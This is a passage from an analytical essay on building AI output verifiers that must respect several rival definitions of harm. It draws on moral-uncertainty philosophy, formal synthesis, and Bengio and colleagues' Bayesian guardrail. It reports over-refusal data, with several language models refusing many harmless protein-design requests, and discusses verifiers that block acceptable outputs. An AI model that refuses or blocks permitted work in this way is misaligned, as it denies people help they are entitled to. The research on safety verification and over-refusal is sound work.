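Harman's case against hedging itself concerns a father, Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a conservative speaker, Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that teaching women to drive is a grave wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, hedging implies he should break his promise. Harman thinks Bob should teach Sue to drive, and that Sue could reasonably resent him if he refused, even if she knew he was refusing only to avoid a moral risk.

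Weatherson argues from people's motives instead. Carla is baking a cake and has a bottle that almost certainly contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Martha wants a steak and is almost certain, correctly in the example, that eating meat is permissible. Weatherson thinks Carla must leave the sweetener out but Martha may eat the steak, and he admits that this isn't intuitive. Carla has a reason to hold back because she might kill somebody. To hold back, Martha would have to be motivated by a wish to avoid wrongdoing, whatever wrongdoing turned out to be. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, Weatherson calls this moral fetishism. He thinks good people care about their children, honesty and fairness, and don't need a further concern with rightness as such. His *Normative Externalism* (2019) extends the view from action to belief.

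Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, gives another reason for treating moral uncertainty differently from uncertainty about ordinary facts. Some ordinary facts may be impossible to find out even in principle, and innocent ignorance of them is an excuse. Ignorance of moral facts is arguably no excuse, because they are accessible in principle.

In *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, Sepielli (2016) denies that hedging requires the motive Weatherson describes, and he also denies that such a motive is bad. He adds that the quality of a person's motives doesn't settle whether she ought to hedge.

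### Applying the objection to a designer

These philosophers write about people deciding how to act. A designer choosing a specification differs from Martha and Bob in ways that weaken the externalists' arguments.

Harman's argument depends on a close link between what someone should do, given her beliefs, and whether she is to blame. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that a norm can be useful without excusing those who follow it. In his view, hedging is a person's best try at doing what she has reason to do when she doesn't know what that is. A designer needs such a norm, because nobody can turn "use the correct definition of harm" into a specification. Even an externalist designer has to write down some definition, and would probably use whichever seemed most credible. Harman can reply that a person's best try may still be wrong, which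 would be a good reason not to let a certificate excuse the designer from blame if an output passes every candidate definition and then harms someone.

The argument from motives is even weaker here, because a verifier has no motives and a designer who hedges may just want to avoid harming people. Weatherson allows that the risk of acting in a cowardly way, or of free-riding on others, can be a reason not to act. He adds in a footnote that the important distinction is between wrongness itself and properties like harming another person. Doubt about whether an output harms someone is doubt about a property of this kind, so his view seems to allow it as a reason to hedge.

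He also points out that if Martha were certain that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible, she could deduce from her slight doubt about eating meat that eating it is wrong. She could not then coherently remain almost sure that it was permissible. A designer who claimed that whatever might be harmful is harmful would make the same mistake. The strict rule avoids this mistake if it determines only which outputs the verifier withholds, without classifying them as harmful.

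Part of the case for hedging also doesn't apply to many verification problems, because it depends on having a safe option. Martha can order tofu, which everyone in the example agrees is permissible. Weatherson leaves public policy out of his argument because legislators rarely have an option like that. Banning meat restricts people's liberty, perhaps without sufficient reason, and so carries its own moral risk. Verifiers often lack a safe option too. Every option in the burning house was harmful by some definition, and so was the chatbot's refusal to answer the patient. In such cases, a designer can at best compare the risks.

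Weatherson agrees that Frank acts badly but explains this partly by his job, since a dean has a duty to reflect the school's policies and viewpoints as well as his own judgement. The designer of a widely used system is more like a dean than a diner, because she acts on behalf of people who disagree. This gives her a reason to take rival definitions seriously even if moral doubt is irrelevant to individuals, but it supports using a fair procedure more directly than it supports weighting the definitions by credence.

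The example of Bob and Sue is more troubling for a designer. Suppose one candidate definition counted teaching a woman to drive as a grave harm. Under the weighted rule on amounts of harm, a credence of 10% in that definition could be enough to stop a chatbot from giving Sue advice on parking. The strict rule would block the advice however small the credence. Sepielli avoids this result in Bob's own case by making the right action depend on how probable the moral claims are, not on how confident Bob is in them. Bob may be 10% confident in the claim about women's proper role, but Sepielli puts its probability at or near zero, while acknowledging that he is expressing his own credences. For a verifier, this safeguard depends on the judgement of whoever sets the numbers or admits definitions to the set.

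Harman would not accept even well-supported credences as a guide. She argues that someone could be justified in holding a false moral view, for instance because he trusted what others had told him, and still be to blame for acting on it. A reviewer of Weatherson's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests a middle ground between following the principles a person thinks the evidence supports and following those it actually supports. On this view, a person can make a good-faith effort to do her best with the evidence she has and should have. A design team can at least show that it made such an effort by recording which definitions it considered and why it rejected some of them.

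### Doubt about morality and doubt about a word

Weatherson describes a variant of Frank's case in which Frank and his committee agree about everything except what makes actions right. They know the effects of both plans and which ethical tests each plan passes. Plan A fails only one, Kant's categorical imperative, and a minority of the committee thinks this is decisive. Weatherson thinks the minority's opinion shouldn't matter to Frank at all.

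Rival definitions of harm can leave a designer in a similar position. The verifier uses the same world model for every definition, so everyone may agree on how well off the patient would be after each output. This raises the question of what anyone is still unsure about.

Sometimes the only remaining doubt is about the word "harm". Suppose one engineer calls answer A harmful because the patient ends up worse off than she is now, and another calls it harmless because nothing better was available, but both want the chatbot to give it. A rule that blocked answer A to respect both definitions would give neither engineer what they wanted. They would do better to drop the word "harm", as Bradley advises, and specify which outcomes the system must avoid.

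The bank chatbot's lie, by contrast, raises moral doubt. The lie left the customer better off than silence would have but worse off than the truth would have. People who choose different baselines for this case probably disagree about whether a bank may deceive its customers so long as they still gain something. If they stopped using the word "harm", they would still disagree about whether the chatbot may tell the lie. The dispute between externalists and defenders of hedging therefore applies in full to this case.

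A simple test of whether doubt about a definition could justify hedging is to describe an output and all its effects without using the word "harm", then ask whether people who favour different definitions still disagree about releasing it. Hedging is worth considering only if they do.

The word "harm" itself matters when a law or contract uses it. A developer who doesn't know how a court will interpret "harm" in a statute is unsure what judges will decide, which is an ordinary fact about the future. Externalists don't object to hedging against that kind of uncertainty.

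A conflict between definitions can also point to a fact the designer has missed. In another of Harman's cases, Betsy doesn't know what a button does. An adviser whose moral views she rightly trusts is 90% sure she must press it and 10% sure that pressing it would be gravely wrong. Harman thinks Betsy should not press the button, because the advice suggests a 10% chance that pressing it does something like killing an innocent person. Similarly, if a toxicologist objects to an output that every candidate definition has cleared, the designer should first check whether the world model leaves out an effect the toxicologist knows about.

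## Requiring an output to pass every definition

The strict rule guarantees that any output that passes is harmless, given two assumptions. The first is that the right definition of harm, Dₖ, is one of the candidates. The second is that the world model is sound, meaning that the possibilities it includes cover everything that could really happen after an output. An output that passes is in every safe set, so it is in Sₖ and is therefore harmless. Nobody has to know which candidate is Dₖ, and the guarantee doesn't depend on credences, so a designer who gave Dₖ a credence of 0.01 gets the same protection as one who gave it 0.99.

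The list can leave out the right definition as long as everything that definition counts as harmful is harmful by at least one candidate. For example, a verifier whose candidates include the counterfactual and threshold conditions also covers Meyer's disjunctive notion. Adding a copy of a definition doesn't change which outputs pass, so designers needn't agree on whether two similar definitions count as one or two.

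The world model must cover more as definitions are added. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification and, if feasible, to err on the side of including too much. With several definitions, it must cover every effect relevant to any of them. A model that accurately predicts the patient's future welfare may still be wrong about what would have happened after a refusal. A certificate for the counterfactual definition would then be unreliable, even if the certificate for the temporal definition was reliable.

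Ignoring credences also lets one improbable definition block an output. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, Van de Poel (2025) objects for this reason to a related rule, maximin, which selects the option whose worst assessment by any moral theory is the least bad. In his example, a government chooses between no lockdown, a partial lockdown and a full lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a libertarian theory with a credence of only 0.2 determines the choice.

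### Checking an output and finding one

Once an output is fixed, a verifier can check it against one definition at a time. *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a paper on using large reasoning models to build systems from logical specifications, describes the general method. A typical specification has assumptions about the environment and m guarantees that the system must provide. To check a finished system, the verifier can solve m independent problems, determining in each whether the assumptions together imply one of the guarantees. The strict rule splits into separate checks in the same way if the world model supplies the assumptions and "harmless by Dᵢ" is the i-th guarantee.

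The checks can run in parallel, and the total work is the sum of the work for each check rather than the product. If someone proposes an eleventh definition, the verifier needs one new check and the ten existing certificates remain valid. *Safraless compositional synthesis* points out why this is convenient: in practice, specifications are sets of properties that people keep adding to, deleting from and modifying.

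Finding an output that passes is harder. An output that passes D₁ and another that passes D₂ can't usually be combined into one that passes both. In the burning house, for example, no option passes both definitions. *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis* (2021) proves that designers can build a system in separate pieces if the parts of the specification are independent. Each piece controls its own output variables and runs alongside the others. Rival definitions of harm all apply to the same output, so they will rarely be independent in this sense.

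The search therefore has to apply the definitions jointly. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) treats each requirement as a game between the system and its environment. The system can meet two requirements together only if it can win the product of the two games, in which each position is a pair of positions from the originals. The product of ten games with ten positions each could have ten billion positions. The paper's method reduces the work by solving one game first and keeping only the positions from which the system can still win before adding the next game. A search for harmless outputs could likewise discard every output that is harmful under D₁ before checking the rest against D₂.

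Dalrymple and colleagues compare searching for an output to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking the output to confirming that it is a needle. The obvious arrangement is to have a capable AI system search and a simple, trusted verifier check what it finds. But an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no output passes every definition. Proving that requires considering the definitions together. For example, when *Natural Synthesis* checks a claim that no system could meet a specification, it splits the problem by assumption but keeps all the guarantees in every part.

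### Two limits on probability

When an output's consequences are uncertain, "passing every definition" can mean either that the probability of harm under each definition is at most ε (a separate limit) or that the probability of harm under at least one definition is at most ε (a joint limit).

An output can meet a limit on the probability of violating each definition and still have a much higher probability of violating at least one. Suppose there are ten definitions and an output has a 0.01 probability of violating each, so it meets a limit of 0.01 applied to each definition separately. The probability that it violates at least one is also 0.01 if the same accidents would violate all ten, about 0.096 (1 − 0.99¹⁰) if the violations are independent, and 0.10, the maximum, if no two definitions are ever violated together.

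If exactly one definition is right, the separate limit is the appropriate one. If Dₖ is right, the probability of harm is pₖ, which is at most ε. An event that violates only the other nine definitions isn't a harm, so there is no reason to count it. The overall probability of harm is also at most ε for any credences, because a weighted average of the pᵢ can't be greater than the largest of them.

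Some planning methods deal with unknown facts in a similar way. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot on a grid of hexagons. When the robot tries to move forward, it succeeds with a probability of 0.8, but it may then end up in either of two cells, depending on its exact position, and the planner has no probabilities for the two cells. The paper calls a strategy robust if it completes the task with at least a required probability however such unknowns turn out. The planner uses the worst case and does not add together failures from cases that cannot both occur. Setting a separate limit for each definition of harm works the same way.

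A joint limit makes more sense on other views of what the candidate definitions represent. If harm is disjunctive, as Meyer suggests, violating any one of the tests may be a harm, so the total chance of a violation matters. That total also matters if "harm" is vague and a certificate is supposed to bound the chance that "this output is harmless" is false on at least one sharpening of the word. If the definitions belong to groups who disagree about harm, each group might reasonably ask only for a separate limit on what it regards as harm.

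A joint limit is also harder to check, because the exact probability of violating at least one definition depends on how the violations overlap. The verifier can avoid calculating the overlap by limiting the probability of violating each of n definitions to ε/n, where ε is the joint limit. With ten definitions and a joint limit of 0.01, each definition's limit would be 0.001. Meeting these separate limits always satisfies the joint limit, but they are stricter than necessary if the same events tend to violate several definitions.

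### Small risks over many outputs

Limiting the risk of each output does not keep the total risk low. If each output has a 0.01 probability of doing harm by the right definition, and the outputs are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 outputs does harm is about 63%. Even with a limit of one in a million, a service that produced a million outputs a day could still have about a 63% chance of doing harm each day.

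Philosophers know this problem from a debate about absolute prohibitions that began with Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* recounts their main example. Two skiers are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. You believe you ought to kill a deliberate attacker in defence of others but must never kill someone who is a threat by accident, and you can't tell which these skiers are. Suppose you may shoot if the probability that a skier is innocent is below 0.1, and for each skier it is 0.09. You may then shoot either one, but if you shoot both, the probability of killing at least one innocent person is about 0.17.

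Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that an absolute prohibition runs into problems at any risk threshold. It forbids almost everything if it applies whenever there is any risk of breaking it, and almost nothing if it applies only when a violation is certain. With any threshold in between, some pairs of acts, like the two shootings, are permissible separately but not together. Criminal courts, in his example, could never convict anyone if they required absolute certainty of guilt, but with any lower standard they are virtually certain to punish some innocent people over time.

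A verifier, like a court, applies one standard of proof to a long series of cases. A limit of zero is a little more practical for a verifier than for a court, because a world model can rule an event out completely. The verifier can then prove that the event's probability is zero, though only according to the model.

Tarsney replies to Jackson and Smith that absolute prohibitions apply to each choice separately, so the combined risk of two choices doesn't count against either. He admits the odd consequence that, if a single bullet could kill both skiers, you may fire it only if you could also have shot them separately. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply instead, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, that moral constraints protect individual people, so there is no need to add up risks to different people.

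Tarsney's reply doesn't help a designer much, because the designer makes one decision for all the outputs, which is to release a system with a certain limit. The view of Aboodi and colleagues is easier to apply, and it suggests limiting the risk to each person instead of the risk from each output. If a million patients each receive one answer with a one-in-a-million risk, no patient faces more than that risk. But a patient who receives 1,000 such answers faces a risk of about 0.1%.

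A health authority would probably still care how many patients the chatbot harmed in total. The verifier can limit this directly, because a safety specification can apply to a whole policy as well as to a single output. The probability of any harm in a million outputs stays below 1% if the risk from each output is below one in 100 million. If each definition has its own limit, these risks add up across outputs under each definition, but not across definitions.

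None of this determines what ε should be. Tarsney derives a threshold from the principle that you shouldn't choose an option if an alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of moral value and more likely to reach some. In the simplest cases, the principle forbids an act once the probability that it is wrong reaches 0.5. He accepts that this threshold seems far too permissive for a judge who may be punishing an innocent person, and he presents it as a minimum standard of caution. A verifier would need a much lower limit, which its designer would have to justify in some other way.

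### When nothing passes

In the medical example, the strict rule rejects both the refusal and answer A. The verifier can't default to blocking every answer, because a blocked answer is a refusal. Dalrymple and colleagues say that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, but the strict rule can't be satisfied in this example.

In this case, answer A would pass if not for a single definition, the bare temporal test. Before combining definitions, a designer could look for ones like this by checking whether each allows at least one option in every situation the system is likely to face.

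The burning house is different, because each definition allows something and the conflict arises only when the verifier applies both. Van de Poel's lockdown example has the same structure. In one version, he classifies each option as permissible or impermissible:

| Option | Utilitarian theory | Social justice theory | Libertarian theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
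| Partial lockdown | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Full lockdown | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |

He uses the table to illustrate the rule of choosing the option most likely to be permissible. Under the strict rule, none of the government's options would be acceptable, including leaving things as they are.

Checking definitions in pairs can miss conflicts of this kind. Suppose there are three possible outputs and three definitions, and each definition rules out a different output. Any two definitions leave one output that passes both, but no output passes all three.

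A designer might hope that a more capable system would find an option that passes. In some cases, there is a proof that no such option exists. The best-known example comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) examined scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Three reasonable tests of fairness between two groups are:

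- **Equal positive predictive value (PPV).** Of the people flagged as high-risk, the same share in each group go on to reoffend.
- **Equal false negative rate (FNR).** Of the people who reoffend, the score misses the same share in each group.
- **Equal false positive rate (FPR).** Of the people who don't reoffend, the score wrongly flags the same share in each group.

If failing any of these tests wrongs the people in one group, each test gives a candidate definition of harm. Let p be the base rate, which is the share of a group who reoffend. The score correctly flags a share p(1 − FNR) of the group. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Dividing the wrongly flagged by the 1 − p who don't reoffend gives

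FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, so the score passes the first two tests. With 1,000 people in each group and base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the numbers are as follows.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 60 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
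| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.086 |

The score must fail the test of equal false positive rates. When the base rates differ, a score that catches any reoffenders can pass all three tests only if it flags nobody wrongly. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that, for scores with many levels, three comparable conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

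Equalizing the false positive rates would make the miss rates unequal. To lower the higher false positive rate to 0.086 while keeping PPV at 0.8, the score would have to miss about 66% of reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate, compared with 20% in the other. The designer could instead loosen a test, for example by tolerating a difference of 0.12 between the false positive rates. But while the base rates differ, no score that flags some people correctly and others wrongly can pass all three exact tests.

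### Choosing which definition to violate

Designers of self-driving cars often face conflicting requirements. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) says that guaranteeing every rule under all conditions is generally infeasible, and describes ways to allow justified violations. In minimum-violation planning, breaking a rule adds a penalty, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) uses rewards for satisfied specifications instead, which has much the same effect. Its algorithm finds the best plan in a single procedure, without trying every subset of the specifications (1,024 subsets for ten specifications).

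If each violated definition adds one penalty point, the refusal in the medical example scores 2 and answer A scores 1, so the chatbot gives answer A. In the burning house example, each option violates one definition, so the designer has to break the tie with unequal penalties. Setting them requires judging how likely each definition is to be right or how serious its harm is, which the strict rule didn't require. Near-copies of a definition also start to matter. Adding two slight variants of the temporal test would raise answer A's score to 3 and the refusal's to 4, and a few variants that only answer A violated would reverse the result.

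Minimum-violation planning also loses the guarantee. If the temporal definition is right, the chatbot harms the patient by giving answer A. The verifier can show only that an output is harmless if the right definition is one that the output satisfies, so the certificate should list the definitions that the output violates.

A designer can avoid penalties by ranking the definitions. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, take this approach to driving. They object to weights because weights depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misinterpret and take a lot of tuning. In their example, a broken-down vehicle is blocking the lane, and a car can get past only by breaking the rule about staying in its lane. The planner compares possible routes by the most important rule and moves on to the next rule only if they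 tie. The best route passes the vehicle safely and then returns to the lane, and the worst causes a collision.

If the abandonment definition ranks above the means definition in the burning house, the controller turns on the lights and attempts an evacuation. With the opposite ranking, it chooses one of the three options that leave people in the fire. A ranking fully protects people under the top definition whenever some option satisfies it, but they lose protection under a lower definition wherever it conflicts with a higher one. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) allows trade-offs by weight between rules with the same priority, but no amount of compliance with lower-priority rules can justify breaking a higher one. The robot in that paper can report which rules it broke when asked.

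Rankings work less well with probabilities. Suppose one output has a 0.0100 probability of violating the top definition and no chance of violating the next, while another has a 0.0099 probability of violating the top definition and is certain to violate the next. A strict ranking favours the second output because its probability of violating the top definition is 0.0001 lower. Halder and colleagues group the amounts of violation into a limited number of levels so that an ordinary solver can handle the problem. Grouping probabilities this way would make the two outputs tie on the top definition if both fell in the same level. But it would also bring back thresholds, and a tiny difference between two probabilities could still decide the result if they fell on either side of one.

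Another approach is to specify a fallback. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) uses an "ordered disjunction", an instruction to achieve A if possible and otherwise at least B. For the burning house, A could be satisfying both definitions and B satisfying the abandonment definition. In the paper's scoring method, a plan has a dissatisfaction score of 1/3 if it achieves A, 2/3 if it achieves only B, and 1 if it achieves neither. The planner minimises the expected score, so it would treat achieving B for certain as equally good as a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of neither, since both have an expected score of 2/3. To guarantee the fallback, a designer would have to make it a fixed requirement.

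Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that follows a "rulebook", in which some rules rank above others. When the car leaves the situations its designers planned for, a backup system maintains a smaller set of core safety requirements. The designers don't have to rank every pair of rules. This might suit rival definitions of harm, since people may agree that one definition matters more than another without agreeing on a complete order. But Halder and colleagues note that a rulebook can leave several options that its rankings can't separate, and choosing between them then requires another method.

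The simplest repair is to exempt refusal, so that the system may always do nothing. The safe set is then never empty, and the guarantee still covers every output except the refusal. But both running examples still end badly. The strict rule still blocks answer A, so the chatbot refuses to help and the patient's welfare falls to 0.3 instead of 0.5. The smart-home controller leaves people in a burning house. The exemption amounts to assuming that refusals do no harm, an assumption that Beckers and colleagues criticise in definitions that use inaction as the baseline.

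The designer may be able to add a better default. Suppose the chatbot can hand the patient over to a nurse who keeps her welfare at 0.6. The patient is then no worse off than she is now, better off than after a refusal, and above the causal account's default of 0.4, so the handover passes all three definitions. The world model then has to include the nurse, and the certificate is only as reliable as the model's prediction that a nurse will be free to take the call.

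## How much acceptable output the strict rule blocks

Even when the strict rule accepts some outputs, it may over-block, meaning that it rejects others that the right definition of harm, whichever it is, would accept. Adding a definition to the list never reduces over-blocking, because a new definition can only remove outputs from the safe set.

### How the errors add up

Suppose definition Dᵢ wrongly flags a share fᵢ of the acceptable outputs, and the strict rule wrongly blocks a share F of them. Then

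max(f₁, …, fₙ) ≤ F ≤ f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ.

F is at least the largest fᵢ because the strict rule blocks everything that definition flags. It is at most the sum because the sum counts every wrongly blocked output at least once. If the definitions err independently, an acceptable output passes only by escaping all n errors, so

F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ).

The table gives F when each definition wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs.

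| Number of definitions | Same outputs flagged by all | Independent errors | No output flagged twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 15% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |

These figures assume that every definition makes errors. The right definition flags no acceptable outputs, so if it is one of the ten, only nine make errors and the figure for independent errors is 37%. In practice, even the check against the right definition will block some acceptable outputs, because a verifier has to reject harmless outputs that it can't prove harmless, and a conservative world model will overstate some risks.

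A real list's place in the range depends on how much the definitions' errors overlap. For example, if the default in the causal account is raised from 0.4 to 0.5, the new definition flags everything the old one did and perhaps a little more. Ten versions with different defaults therefore block no more than the version with the highest default. But the bare temporal test flags good advice to people whose health was declining anyway. A counterfactual definition whose baseline is the best available answer flags a useful answer whenever a slightly better one exists. There is no obvious reason for those two groups of outputs to coincide.

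A designer includes several definitions of harm in case the favourite is wrong. Near-copies of the favourite block little extra output, but they also add little protection. Definitions that differ from the rest protect the most, and they also tend to block the most acceptable output.

A designer can estimate over-blocking without knowing which definition is right. Suppose that, of 1,000 sample outputs, D₁ accepts 900, D₂ accepts 800 and both accept 720. The strict rule then wrongly blocks 180 of 900 acceptable outputs (20%) if D₁ is right, or 80 of 800 (10%) if D₂ is right. These rates depend heavily on the sample. For example, the temporal test would flag far more good answers in a hospice than in a sports clinic.

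The system can also try again after the rule blocks an output, so the request may still get an answer. If the rule blocks 40% of acceptable drafts at random, it blocks five in a row only about 1% of the time. But some errors depend on the request more than on the draft. For example, the temporal test would reject every draft for a patient whose decline nobody can stop.

### Refusals and disagreements in practice

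Researchers have measured over-blocking in deployed AI systems, which they call over-refusal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on 47 sets of three matched prompts about protein design. The prompts in each set gave the same task with different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a "dual-use" target such as a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Each model received each prompt five times. The table gives refusal rates for some of the models in May 2026.

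| Model | Harmless human protein | Dual-use target |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% |

A low refusal rate in the first column doesn't show good judgement by itself. Llama refused none of the harmless requests, but in a separate test with 15 prompts that openly sought help with something harmful, it refused only once in 75 trials. The change from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 resembles adding a superfluous definition, because refusals of harmless requests more than doubled while refusals of dual-use requests were already at 100% and could not rise. The dual-use prompts also described legitimate research, so refusing them all isn't clearly right. The study is a company preprint that covers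 only one scientific field, and its results include the effect of any filters around the model because it measures what users receive.

The refusal rates give a rough estimate of how many harmless requests a laboratory would lose if it acted only on those that both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were willing to answer. The models refused 33.3% and 57.9% of harmless requests respectively, so the laboratory would lose between 57.9% and 91.2% of them, or 72% if the refusals were independent. The refusals are unlikely to overlap completely. Across all three kinds of target, GPT-5.5 refused 97% of requests to write bioinformatics scripts but only 57% of those to predict protein structures, whereas the Claude models were more lenient about scripts than about most design tasks. Weidener and colleagues also found that DeepSeek R1 tended to refuse different prompts from the Claude models, but it refused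 only 0.4% of the harmless requests, so adding it would increase the loss by at most that much.

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps, because a refusal at any step can stop an automated research pipeline. If a verifier has an independent 5% chance of wrongly blocking each step, 40% of ten-step tasks will stop before the end. If it applies ten definitions, each with its own independent 5% chance of wrongly blocking a step, about 0.6% of tasks will finish.

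Over-refusal also varies between models outside biology. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studied how older open models respond when users ask them to adopt a persona from a particular social group. It reports false refusal rates of almost 0 for Llama 3 models, but 13.18% for a medium-sized Gemma 2 model on a task about offensiveness.

Content classifiers come closer to the strict rule, because developers often combine several grounds for blocking. *Bielik Guard* (2026), an evaluation of classifiers for Polish text, counts a text as unsafe if a classifier flags it in any of its 5 to 15 categories. This is a union of flagged sets, though the categories describe different kinds of harm within one policy. A text that promotes self-harm is unsafe even if it contains no hate speech, so the lack of a hate-speech flag is no reason to think the self-harm flag is a mistake.

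Different developers' classifiers can disagree about the same kind of harm. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems for detecting hate speech about 125 groups and attributed their disagreements to systematic differences in where they set the boundary for hate speech. One test sentence, described by the Annenberg School for Communication, said that everyone in a group was a great person but used a slur for the group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation system treated the slur as harmful whatever the context, while others seemed to give more weight to the sentence's positive sentiment. The strict rule, applied to all seven systems, would block the sentence.

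Qwen3Guard, another classifier, labels an input "controversial" when reasonable policies could classify it differently, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Its strict mode treats controversial inputs as unsafe, and its loose mode treats them as safe. The strict mode fits one public dataset, Aegis, better because that dataset's own policy is stricter. A designer faces the same choice over borderline cases of a vague word.

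Classifiers can disagree even when they share a definition. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 4 and Llama Guard, a safety-specialised model from the same family, both received the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard often failed to flag insults and profanities as rude, although the policy explicitly covered them. A raw disagreement rate therefore includes both differences between definitions and mistakes in applying them.

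An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the sample and the verifier fixed and changing only the definition. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) does something similar for images, training a classifier under one of five safety policies and testing it under others not used in training.

None of these studies tested the counterfactual, temporal or causal definitions of harm. Their policies mostly list forbidden kinds of content, while the philosophical definitions compare levels of welfare, so the refusal rates don't indicate the value of fᵢ for the temporal test. The studies did find that systems with similar purposes block noticeably different things, which is a reason not to count on complete overlap.

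### Dropping the least credible definitions

The main remedy for over-blocking is to check only the definitions that are credible enough. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for doing this with rival theories of how the world behaves, where one theory is right but nobody knows which. A majority vote among the theories fails if the right one is in the minority. Taking the highest probability of harm that any theory predicts gives a safe upper bound, but it lets the least plausible theory block everything.

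Their solution is to ignore members whose theories have become too implausible. Each theory starts with a prior, its credence before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then raises or lowers the credence according to how well the theory predicted the data, and the updated credence is the posterior. The guardrail ranks the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest and keeps the n-th theory if

Pₙ ≥ α(P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ),

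where P₁ to Pₙ are the posteriors of the first n theories and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose the posteriors are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing each by the running total gives 1, 0.375, 0.158, 0.040 and 0.010. With α at 0.05, the guardrail keeps the first three theories. With α at 0.005, it keeps all five.

The guarantee in Proposition 4.5 of the paper depends on δ, the tolerated probability of failure. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability predicted by the theories in the set. For a prior of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, α must be below 0.005.

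The proof depends on how far misleading data can lower the true theory's posterior. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of that posterior to a share price that is never expected to rise. If such a price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell if it reached that level, and expect a profit. So the chance that the posterior ever falls to a twentieth of its prior is at most 5%. In the example, the posterior therefore has at least a 95% chance of always staying above 0.005. The running total of the posteriors is never more than 1, so a theory whose posterior is above 0.005 meets the condition for staying in the set.

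In practice, the designer doesn't know the true theory's prior and has to assume a minimum for it. A lower minimum requires a lower α, which lets more theories block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a "bandit", a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see, and its average reward was the number of those features that counted. The agent had to learn which ones counted by pulling arms. If any reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended in a death. Otherwise the episode ended after 25 turns, or sooner if the guardrail rejected every arm.

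Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near 0, so there were few deaths and little reward. When α was near 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed roughly like a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of arms with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

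The agent began by treating the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of features as equally likely. Under the proposition's condition, guaranteeing the bound with 95% probability would therefore require a very cautious α, below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. In the simulation, the bound held much more often than the proposition guarantees at larger values of α, so a designer might choose a less cautious value based on tests, though without proof that the bound would hold. Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

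### Applying the method to definitions

The theories in the bandit experiment differed about rewards, but harm always meant an explosion. Using the method to choose between definitions of harm would extend the result. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by letting the posterior include doubt about how to interpret a safety specification, but they don't test it. They leave it to future work to build a process that would supply data about harm.

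Rival definitions are hard to rule out because they often predict the same observations. Bengio and colleagues discuss two theories that differ only in whether "harm" means that harm has occurred or that someone has recorded it. As long as the recording works, data can't change the ratio between their credences. Similarly, observing more patients can't show whether the temporal or the causal definition is right. People's judgements about cases could provide evidence, but only if the designer assumes that those judgements track the right definition.

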